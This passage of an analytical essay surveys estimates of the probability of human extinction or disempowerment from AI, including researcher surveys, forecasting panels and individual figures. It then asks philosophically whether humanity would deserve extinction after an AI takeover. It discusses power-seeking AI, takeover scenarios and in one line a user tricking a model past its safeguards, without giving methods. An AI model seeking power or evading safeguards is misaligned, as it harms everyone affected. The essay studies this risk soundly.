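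The bias is real, but it explains only part of the disagreement. Soares multiplied his own off-the-cuff figures for the six steps and got 69 per cent. With three steps he got 77 per cent, which he still thought was a bit too low. Most of the gap between him and Carlsmith comes from two of the six steps. Carlsmith gives a 40 per cent chance that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, while Soares gives 90. Carlsmith also gives a 40 per cent chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment, because he thinks people might respond in time. Soares gives 95, because he doubts that many systems would be strong enough to do so much damage but too weak to take over.

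Readers can also miss how strong a claim a low probability makes. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5 per cent chance of disaster before 2070 means 95 per cent confidence that none will happen by then, which seemed far too confident to them. To guard against this effect, Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms, asking how likely things were to go well, but he kept his numbers consistent with the original.

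### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which she wrote with Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the results of the third survey, the 2023 one cited earlier for its forecasts of AI progress. The participants had all published in leading AI venues. One question was about the probability, with no date specified, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

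The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. For example, if five people answer 1, 2, 5, 13 and 60 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.2. The median is the middle answer, while the mean gives more weight to the most worried researchers. Neither is an agreed estimate, so "AI researchers put the risk at 5 per cent" is misleading on its own.

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results only came out in September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, says that 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or lasting disempowerment. The median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18. Hanania writes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more,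 and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The answers predate the Hugging Face attack by a year and a half, so they don't show how researchers reacted to it.

Only about a tenth of the people who received the fourth survey replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true median would be lower. Grace and her colleagues checked for this bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but the more worried members of each group may still have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the head of the survey says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

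The wording of the questions also affects the answers. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans by 2047, but put the date at 2116 when asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, although the two achievements sound nearly the same. Wording had a smaller effect on the questions about disaster. Between 38 and 51 per cent of participants, depending on the phrasing, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about how far the field can go. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner than their colleagues do, which could make them more hopeful or more afraid.

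The answer can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the 2023 question, and the median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. Some of the gap may be due to an added phrase about AI development continuing unimpeded, or to the more than two years between the surveys, but people who attend such an event are probably also more worried about extinction than most.

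The general public is worried too. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 per cent answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That figure is the share of people who gave those answers, not an estimate of the probability. Two people who both think the chance is one in ten might reasonably answer differently, one calling it somewhat likely and the other unlikely.

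*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. When the models reasoned more, their estimates barely changed but their uncertainty grew, mostly towards higher risk. The models learned from text that people wrote, including many discussions of these surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

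### Forecasting tournaments and panels

Knowing how AI works doesn't make AI researchers good at forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute brought experts and superforecasters together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams for several months, and could revise their answers. In the final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12 per cent for the AI experts and 2.1 per cent for the superforecasters.

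The two groups stayed far apart after months of argument, which suggests that they didn't disagree simply because one lacked information the other had. Superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within a year or two, which is a reason to take their low figure seriously, but nobody has a record on questions about 2100. Both groups also underestimated short-term AI progress. The institute later reported that the experts had given AI only an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

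In spring 2026 the institute asked its newer panels about an AI disaster that would kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or some 800 million people. At that threshold, more than seven billion people would survive. Bloomberg's journalists, in an article Insider.gr published in Greek, call these panels the best attempt they know of to forecast AI. They write that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all, and that it probably won't, but the odds are worryingly high.

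Readers have to check exactly what such a panel predicts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* discusses a correction concerning a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had presented 23 per cent as the probability of this scenario, and changed its wording after a critic noticed the mistake. The experts had actually predicted that 23 per cent of the panel's members would say in 2030 that the scenario was the closest match to what had happened. The two can be very different. If everyone were certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the chance that most of the panel would choose it would be zero.

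### What well-known people have said

Most individual estimates available in late 2026 come from interviews and social media posts. Irving and Nanda gave theirs, listed in the table below, in video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Smartmania summarised the interviews. Hinton's comes from the BBC's *Newsnight*, as quoted in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes Amodei's wording, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) includes Christiano's.

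| Person | Event | Date or condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "Doom", not defined | None | No figure, but "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Scribner |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "In the very near term" | "Meaningful risk" | Chivers |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" | International Business Times |
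| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% | L.A. Times |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None | At least 10% | Smartmania |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None | 10–25% | Scher and colleagues |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None | About 50% | Smartmania |
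| Nate Soares, MIRI | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 (given in 2021) | 77% or more | Soares |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom", not defined | None | 99.99% | Scribner |

Only Hinton and Hubinger give figures for the same event and period, and their figures are not independent, because Hubinger's was already in the news when Hinton said it did not seem unreasonable. A month earlier, Hinton had told CNN that the risk was between 10 and 20 per cent, but added that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

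Amodei's figure covers much more than extinction. A war or pandemic that destroyed most of civilisation would fit his words even if hundreds of millions of people survived. The table therefore doesn't show that he is more worried about extinction than Hubinger, who works for him.

Soares's figure is the oldest, but his book with Yudkowsky suggests that he has hardly become more optimistic since. Yudkowsky refuses to give a percentage. Their forecast applies only if someone builds superintelligence, so they could consistently believe that humanity has a good chance of surviving by not building it.

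Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees don't represent the AI industry. It found them through its own contacts, they had to be willing to talk about extinction on camera, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. By autumn 2026, Palisade had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. One participant, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI laboratory pays her. Nanda called his own estimate absurdly high. He seems to have meant that it is an absurdly high risk to run, not that he had miscalculated.

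### Whether the numbers mean anything

Shendruk argues that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific and gives authority to a claim without any data behind it. In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in more detail that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can rest on past cases, as when an insurer works out how many drivers of a certain age will crash next year, or on a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate the path of an asteroid. Extinction from AI has neither, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think that forecasters or AI researchers have special knowledge that would make their judgement better than anyone else's.

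Any estimate based on similar past cases depends on which cases we choose, and no fact settles the choice. Comparing a takeover to the arrival of a more intelligent species suggests a high risk, given the human record with other animals, but the risk looks low if we compare the forecast of a takeover to earlier predictions that a new technology would end the world, all of which have been wrong so far. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, because he suspected that detailed visions of the future of this general type usually turn out to be wrong.

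We will not learn much from waiting, either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and we initially think each is equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive after ten years, the first forecaster's chance of being right falls only from 50 to about 47 per cent, because both thought survival was likely. Extinction would be strong evidence for the first forecaster, but nobody would be left to use it. Forecasters can test themselves on related questions, such as how quickly AI improves or whether it escapes its test environments, but someone could predict all of these correctly and still be wrong about extinction.

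These are good reasons not to treat 10 per cent as a measurement, but a personal judgement can still be better or worse supported. Anyone who gives a figure for extinction has to make it consistent with their views on whether superintelligence will arrive, what it would want and who could stop it. Carlsmith wrote down his six numbers, which let Soares find the two steps they disagreed on most. Carlsmith thought rough numbers were better than phrases such as "significant risk" because they make it easier to disagree productively. Christiano's phrase "meaningful risk", for example, could mean 1 per cent or 40, so nobody can tell whether Hubinger would agree with it.

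These numbers are therefore most defensible as a record of what informed people believe and how widely they differ. It is reasonable to say that many people who work on AI put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment between 1 and 25 per cent, but not that science has found the risk to be 10 per cent, or has found no risk.

### Why the two sides disagree

People whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand might disagree about facts, expectations or values. To find out which, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has hosted both optimists and pessimists about AI. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and to sort these into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty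 speakers.

The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments, and found that the conclusions were incompatible in 82 per cent of them. For arguments about jobs, the share was only 37 per cent, because optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things.

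The two sides mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way. But LeCun expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and these would block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks people would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of errors for a century or more, with no second chance if they failed.

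Their disagreement depends on whether people could recover from a failure. If people could recover, LeCun's cycle of attack and defence might continue indefinitely, as it has with computer viruses. If a single failure would be fatal, even a small yearly risk adds up. A risk of 1 per cent a year would come to about 63 per cent over a century.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the reasons they give in public may differ from what convinced them in private. But the finding agrees with an earlier project that Koçak and colleagues describe, in which small groups of opposing experts spent months examining each other's reasons and still hardly changed their views. The two sides disagree mainly about how a technology that doesn't exist yet will behave, rather than about current facts, so the evidence that would settle the matter may not be available until people build it.

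### Deciding without a reliable number

Governments and companies can't put off deciding until that evidence arrives, because continuing to build more powerful AI is also a decision. As Carlsmith says, our actions often express bets about the future even if nobody has made a forecast. A minister who allows development to continue is acting as though the risk is low enough to accept, whether or not she has a number in mind.

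She doesn't need a precise one. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk in half, and she thinks the lost benefits, such as new medicines, are as bad as a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction. Delay is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1 per cent. She should delay whether the risk is 2, 10 or 50 per cent, so the disagreement between Hubinger and Irving doesn't affect her decision. The disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters does, because at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent she should let development continue.

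Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They propose an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, but admit that it would sacrifice some benefits of AI and could create opportunities for authoritarian government. More than half of the researchers who answered a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

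Stakes this high can also lead people to misuse tiny probabilities. If extinction is bad enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it seems to justify almost any sacrifice, and people can invent such a chance for nearly any activity. A case for drastic measures therefore needs reasons to think the risk is well above that level, not only a description of how terrible extinction would be.

One participant in the discussion of Hanania's article noted that some optimists probably give low estimates because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI before it can do any harm. A government that used those estimates as a reason not to regulate would invalidate the assumption that made them low.

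## What it would mean for humanity to deserve its fate

If a government left AI unregulated because it trusted a low estimate of the risk, and a takeover followed, many people would blame the government. The claim that humanity would deserve to die out is much stronger, and it is easy to confuse with weaker claims that sound similar.

### The three parts of a desert claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* divides claims of this kind into three parts: a deserver, the thing deserved (the "desert"), and a desert base, the feature that makes the deserver deserve it. For example, a student deserves a high grade because she did excellent work. In the claim about AI, humanity is the deserver, extinction is the desert, and humanity's failure to prevent a takeover is the base. The subject, penalty and fault premises each support one of these parts.

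In 1970 the philosopher Joel Feinberg listed claims about what people deserve that hardly anyone disputes, including that an athlete deserves a prize for excelling and a criminal deserves the community's contempt for his crimes. He also noted that things other than persons can deserve something, as when people say that a beautiful ancient city deserves preservation. So it isn't a misuse of the word to say that humanity deserves something. But a penalty, unlike preservation, can be deserved only for something the deserving party did or failed to do, and whether a whole species can be at fault is a separate question.

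Philosophers have proposed a rule called the Responsibility Principle, which says that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. This explains why an innocent man doesn't deserve prison even if locking him up would calm a riot. The encyclopedia's counterexamples all involve people who deserve something good, such as diners who deserve compensation because a restaurant served them spoiled food, an insulted woman who deserves an apology, and a sick child who deserves care. None of these cases shows that anyone can deserve a penalty for something they weren't responsible for.

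The Temporality Principle is that nobody can deserve something because of what they will do later. For example, a man who will rob a bank next week does not deserve prison for it today. If this principle is right (some philosophers reject it), humanity does not deserve extinction now for failing to prevent a future takeover, however likely that failure is.

Desert also differs from entitlement, which depends on rules. A cruel grandson may be entitled to a fortune under his grandfather's will even though his kinder cousin deserves it more. No law makes extinction the penalty for losing control of a technology, so the claim that humanity would deserve its fate must be about moral desert.

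Feinberg thought that the most basic things people deserve are attitudes, such as approval and disapproval, and that people deserve rewards or penalties only as fitting expressions of those attitudes. Someone could therefore agree that humanity would deserve severe condemnation for failing to prevent a takeover, but deny that extinction is a fitting way to express it.

### Judgements that are easy to mistake for desert

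Wu, in a University of Reading thesis, argues that desert is a kind of fittingness, separate both from what people may do and from what is good or bad. The difference shows up in everyday cases where a similar judgement is true but nobody deserves what happens:

- Caused: a toddler pulls a pan of hot water off the stove. She caused her burns but did not deserve them.
- Foreseeable: a nurse who volunteers during an epidemic can foresee that she might catch the disease, but she doesn't deserve to be ill.
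- Permissible: an employer with one job and two equally good applicants may turn either of them down. The one who misses out did nothing to deserve it.
- Justified on balance: health officials may be right to quarantine a healthy traveller who could be carrying an infection, but he doesn't deserve confinement.
- Unworthy of survival: a dull local newspaper may not be worth saving. That is a judgement of its quality, and its closure is not a punishment.

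Someone who says humanity would "have it coming" might mean any of these things. If people built an AI despite expert warnings and it killed everyone, some people would have caused a foreseeable disaster, but showing that anyone deserved to die in it would take a further argument.

### Who makes the claim

*Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six arguments. The last, "retributivism", is that humanity deserves to go extinct as punishment for the terrible things it has done. The argument uses the Holocaust, slavery and the World Wars as examples, and it doesn't mention AI. The author doesn't endorse it and finds four of the others more plausible, but says that supporters of extinction cite it and the environmental argument most often.

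The philosopher Todd May has written about extinction as a response to what people do to animals and nature. In *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, a Daily Philosophy review of May's book *Should We Go Extinct?*, Ian James Kidd notes May's suggestion that extinction could be "a proper retribution" and says he would like to hear more about it. Elsewhere May separates whether extinction would be right from whether it would be deserved. In an essay for Literary Hub, he uses "moral hanging" to describe the situation of someone who has done great and irreversible wrong and will do more for as long as they live. He writes that giving up their future is then the right thing to do, but "whether you deserve it is another question". He also sets aside whether humans deserve to die out in his Gulf News essay, *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*

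In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), the philosopher Eric Dietrich proposes that people build AI machines with only the good parts of human nature and then let themselves die out. He thinks that art and science once justified our continued existence despite our cruelty, but no longer do if machines could carry them on. He is judging humanity unworthy of survival. If anything, he would blame people for failing to build their replacements. He also traces much of our worst behaviour to evolution and doubts that education could fix it, which makes it harder to say that people are at fault.

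No philosopher or AI researcher appears to have published a developed defence of the claim that humanity would deserve extinction for failing to prevent an AI takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares, the two writers best known for predicting extinction, clearly don't believe it. In "Why don't you care about the values of any entities", part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the people whom superintelligence would kill "deserve life and happiness and freedom too".

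### The best case for the claim

Someone arguing that humanity would deserve an AI takeover would do best to focus on the gamble of building advanced AI rather than on past atrocities. Suppose a ferry company's own engineers warn that a new ship has a one in ten chance of sinking on its first voyage. The company can afford the repairs, which would take a few months, but it sails on schedule because a rival is about to open the same route. If the ship sinks, the owners can't blame bad luck.

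The defender would say that the danger of AI was also announced in advance. MIRI points out that the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Hinton has said he would warn governments of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 20 years.

The defender would add that people could have taken precautions. In an essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a researcher who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* writes that extinction may be more likely than not but isn't guaranteed, and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Such a ban might be very expensive and hard to enforce, but cheaper precautions exist. A developer can at least delay a release, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

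Finally, the defender would say that the builders went ahead for gain. The Spectator quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that people would build some great companies first.

There is strong evidence that the builders were warned, though they also heard from experts who thought the danger was remote. The evidence about their motives is weaker. One flippant remark doesn't show why thousands of people work on AI, and many of them hope to cure diseases or to make the technology safer than it would be without them. The comparison also leaves out the passengers. If the ferry sank, the owners would be to blame, but most of the people who drowned would not be. Anyone who argues that humanity would deserve its fate still has to explain how everyone could be at fault.

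### Ignorance, inability and honest effort

*Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists five conditions that philosophers have proposed for blame: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. An excuse usually works by showing that one of these is missing.

Developers may plead ignorance, since AI systems that learn for themselves are hard to predict. But people can know that an act is dangerous without knowing how the harm will come about. Someone who fires a rifle into thick fog isn't excused by not knowing whom the bullet might hit. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, also warns against letting developers claim that they can accurately predict the benefits of AI but not the harm.

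Ignorance is a poor excuse when people choose it. Many people are probably tempted, as Gowers was, to avoid the subject because they fear the responsibilities it might bring. But a subsistence farmer who has never heard of superintelligence has a complete excuse, and a researcher who studied the arguments carefully and wrongly concluded that the risk was negligible may have a good one too.

Being unable to prevent a takeover is a different excuse. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of moral responsibility when soldiers and AI together harm civilians, holds that people are blameworthy only if they understood their situation, were able to intervene and were free to decide. AI developers sometimes offer a version of this excuse when they say that if they don't build superintelligence, someone else will. If that is true, a single company can't prevent a takeover by stopping, but it may still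 be wrong to take part. A looter is to blame for stealing a television even if others would have emptied the shop by morning.

People may also have sincerely tried to prevent a takeover and failed. We don't usually blame people who fail after doing all they could, but this excuse is weaker for those who created the danger. A man who lights a campfire in a dry forest and then fights the blaze deserves credit for fighting it, but he is still responsible for starting it. AI companies that work on safety while building more powerful systems are in a similar position, unless they are right that the world would be in more danger without them.

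Developers might also deny that they caused the harm, arguing that the AI's decision was what lawyers call an intervening act, which breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses a related defence, in which a developer blames a user who tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. It would allow this defence only if the trick was sophisticated, so that developers couldn't benefit from weak safeguards. The same reasoning counts against letting developers with weak safeguards put all the blame on the AI.

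The fault premise, that failing to prevent a takeover is blameworthy, is therefore too broad. It is more defensible if limited to people who could have foreseen the risk, could have reduced it without unreasonable sacrifice, and did not seriously try.

### How probability affects fault

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, makes blame depend on what the person believed at the time. The core of the idea can be written as:

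blame = (p − q) × (N − c)/N

Here p is the probability the person gave to the bad outcome if she acted as she did, and q is the probability she gave it if she chose an alternative instead. c is the extra cost of the alternative, and N is a cost high enough to excuse her completely.

Suppose that developers think a takeover is 10 per cent likely if they go ahead and 4 per cent likely if they wait. The difference is 0.06. If the burden of waiting is half of N, their degree of blame falls to 0.03. Their degree of blame is zero if they think a takeover is 10 per cent likely whatever they do, or if they think it is impossible. This is why the fault premise needs a risk that is both foreseeable and avoidable. People are more to blame for failing to prevent a takeover if the risk was 5 per cent and a delay would have removed it than if the risk was 90 per cent and nobody could have reduced it.

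The formula can assign too little blame. Developers who convinced themselves, against all the evidence, that the risk was zero would escape blame, so we should sometimes use what they ought to have believed instead. The formula also has trouble with races. Suppose two companies can each build a system that has a 10 per cent chance of taking over, and each is certain to build it if the other stops. Neither company can lower the risk alone, so each gets a score of zero, even though together they could lower the risk from 10 per cent to nothing.

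The difference in probability also doesn't depend on how bad the outcome is, so 0.06 could describe a broken plate or the death of everyone. A test from American negligence law takes the size of the harm into account. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of taking precautions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars disagree about this test.

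For a 1 per cent risk to 8 billion people, P × L is 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. The fair comparison is between a precaution's cost and the part of the risk it would remove. Suppose an international inspection system cost $100 billion a year for ten years and lowered the risk only from 1 to 0.9 per cent. It would prevent 8 million expected deaths for $1 trillion, or $125,000 each. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by that standard it would be negligent not to pay for the inspections.

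A long delay is harder to judge because it could lead to deaths as well as cost money. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in twenty, a ten-year delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. The delay would be justified if it removed the whole 1 per cent risk, but not if it only lowered the risk to 0.8 per cent, because that would save only 16 million expected lives. People who knew all this and decided against the second kind of delay would not be negligent by Hand's test, even if a takeover followed.

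At a risk of one in a billion, the expected loss (P × L) is only eight deaths, and people accept larger risks whenever they build a motorway. A very small probability can remove fault in two ways. People may have had no reason to think of the danger, or they may have thought of it and reasonably decided it was too small to justify precautions.

Hand's test may still be too lenient towards developers. They could use it to argue that AI's benefits outweigh even a serious risk, although most of the people at risk have never agreed to it. A surgeon may run a 1 per cent risk of killing a patient who has agreed to the operation, but may not operate on a stranger who hasn't, however good the odds. The test also treats a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to 80 million certain deaths, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

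### Recklessness, negligence and luck

Philosophers and lawyers often distinguish two kinds of unjustified risk-taking. As *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) explains, reckless people know about a risk and don't take adequate precautions, while negligent people don't know about it but may have been at fault for not knowing. Someone who drives with brakes she knows are bad is reckless. If she never had them checked, she is negligent. (Hand's test covers a different question, which is whether a precaution was worth taking.)

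People usually judge recklessness more harshly than negligence. A developer who puts the risk of extinction above 10 per cent and keeps building can't claim to be unaware of it, so he has to argue that the gamble is justified or that his own work reduces the risk. A developer who has never looked into the risk might be only negligent. This seems to reward people for not looking, which is one reason to treat negligence as a fault. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* holds that developers have a duty to test AI systems extensively before deployment, but it offers no general answer to how much risk is too much once they have the results.

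Luck makes the question of fault harder. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel imagined a lorry driver who neglects to have his brakes checked and then can't stop when a child runs into the road. Another driver might be just as careless but never meet a child. Most people blame the first driver far more, although the two differ only in their luck.

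Williams's example was a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. Williams thought only success could justify the painter's choice, and the painter couldn't know in advance whether he would succeed. AI developers might likewise hope that curing most diseases would justify the risk they took. But the painter's success wouldn't cancel what he owed his family, and developers who succeeded could still have wronged the people whose lives they risked without asking.

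Suppose people in a hundred worlds take the same gamble with AI, with the same knowledge and motives and a 10 per cent risk of extinction in each world. In about ninety worlds they survive, and perhaps celebrate the builders as heroes. In about ten, everyone dies. If people deserve things only for what they can control, then people in all hundred worlds deserve the same, so those who died deserved extinction only if the survivors deserve it too.

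Someone who thinks humanity would deserve its fate could reply that results matter, since courts punish dangerous drivers more severely if they kill someone. That may be right, but results would have to matter enormously. If humanity took the same risks and survived, it might deserve criticism and tighter regulation, so bad luck alone would have to make it deserve the death of everyone instead.

The view that people are at fault for taking the gamble is easier to defend. It doesn't make blame depend on luck, but it no longer fits the original claim, because people could be at fault even if no takeover happened. Reckless developers would deserve blame now, and the Temporality Principle would be no objection, because they have already taken the risk.

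### Death with Dignity

If people can deserve blame for a careless gamble that succeeds, they may also deserve credit for a serious effort that fails. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post, published on April Fools' Day 2022 but mostly serious, rests on a similar idea. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, that people should do whatever most increases the log odds of survival, and that the way to do this is to think of it as dying with dignity.

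Yudkowsky measures dignity by the log odds of survival, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of extinction. Each doubling of the odds counts as one unit. Doubling the odds raises a 50 per cent chance of survival to about 67 per cent, but a 0.1 per cent chance to only about 0.2 per cent. Both improvements count for the same amount of dignity, so people in a nearly hopeless situation can still earn a great deal of it, even if they all die in the end.

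Yudkowsky was proposing a way to keep working without false hope, not a theory of desert. His units of dignity measure improvements in humanity's odds of survival, so a heroic effort that didn't change those odds would earn nothing, although most people would admire it. Ladish accepts the goal for the sake of argument but finds "dying with dignity" depressing and demotivating. His title borrows a term from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still save the game.

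Even so, Yudkowsky's post draws attention to effort, which the desert argument leaves out. One humanity might dismiss every warning about AI and die out, while another might spend decades on research, treaties and careful testing and die out anyway. Both would have failed to prevent a takeover, but it would be strange to say that they deserved the same fate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an earlier version of its entry on desert, lists "effort deserves success" among people's ordinary beliefs. If that belief is right, the second humanity would have deserved to survive.

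## Whether humanity as a whole can be at fault

In that comparison, the careless humanity and the careful one each behaved like a single person. Real humanity is more than eight billion people who have never made a decision together. The premise in question is that humanity can still be at fault as a whole, which could mean two things.

"Humanity is at fault" could mean that humanity itself is guilty, whatever is true of its members, or that every human being is guilty. In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe uses two sentences about students to separate what is true of people together from what is true of each of them. "The students surrounded the building" can be true although no single student surrounded it, while "The students entered the building" normally means that each of them went in.

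The argument that humanity would deserve extinction has a problem whether it blames each person or humanity as a group. Extinction would kill everyone, so the argument would work best if each person were guilty, but that is very hard to believe. Group guilt is easier to believe because it doesn't require any particular person to be guilty, but for the same reason it doesn't show that any particular person deserves to die. The philosopher Peter French, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), defends the idea that groups can be guilty but denies that a verdict on a group automatically applies to its members.

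### The case for blaming only individuals

In 1948, with the crimes of Nazi Germany in mind, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous". He thought people are guilty only of conduct they themselves considered wrong. R. S. Downie argued in 1969 that blame requires a morally faulty decision, and that groups do not make moral choices. In 2002, Jan Narveson accepted talk of guilty groups as a kind of metaphor, but held that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility.

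These philosophers claim that groups have no minds and so cannot choose, and, separately, that it is unfair to blame people for what others did. Someone could reject the first claim and still accept the second, which is the stronger objection to the argument that humanity would deserve its fate. Lewis's own test is too lenient, though, because it would excuse a man who drives drunk every weekend and has never seen anything wrong with it.

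An individualist can still say that humanity is to blame, as shorthand for saying that many people are. "The audience coughed" is true if enough of its members coughed. But to claim that everyone deserves to die, the individualist would have to find a fault in every person on Earth.

### What a group needs in order to be guilty

Defenders of group responsibility point out that people often blame groups. David Cooper argued in 1968 that we can't always reduce blame for a group to blame for its members, because a group can outlive any particular set of members. If a football club neglects its stadium for sixty years and a stand collapses, the people who began the neglect may no longer belong to the club. French adds that some descriptions, such as "disbanded" or "elected a president", fit only groups.

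Humanity passes both of these tests, since its membership changes every second and it can go extinct, which no individual can. But the dodo went extinct too, and nobody thinks it was at fault. The tests show that some facts about a group are not just facts about its individual members. To be at fault, a group also needs some way of making choices.

Larry May requires less organisation of a group than French does. He says a group acts if its members' relationships let them do things they could not do alone, and some members have the authority to present their actions as the group's. Humanity meets the first condition, since nobody could build a computer chip without suppliers in many countries, but not the second, because nobody has the authority to act for everyone.

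In *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*, Collins concludes that humanity doesn't meet even a low standard for bearing responsibility. She assumes that only moral agents, which can weigh moral reasons and act on them, can bear responsibility. For a group to be an agent, its members must be committed to following a shared decision procedure. The procedure must depend on what the members contribute but work differently from any one member's private thinking. The members must carry out the results in a way that makes their actions the group's as well.

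The United Kingdom qualifies as a group agent, because a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it anyway is carrying out a decision of the state. Even five friends at a beach qualify. If they choose lunch by talking until everyone agrees, and each tries to please the others, they might all agree on pizza that none of them wanted, a decision no member would have made alone. A group is a moral agent if its decision procedure also lets members raise moral reasons.

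Humanity has no procedure of this kind, and Collins names it as one of the groups that fail her test. She thinks the United Nations is a moral agent in its own right, but it can't act on humanity's behalf because humanity isn't an agent. A 1999 UN report said that the international community as a whole shared responsibility for allowing the fall of Srebrenica. On her view, the Security Council could bear some of that responsibility but the international community could not. Likewise, if the United Nations failed to act on AI, the United Nations would be at fault, not humanity.

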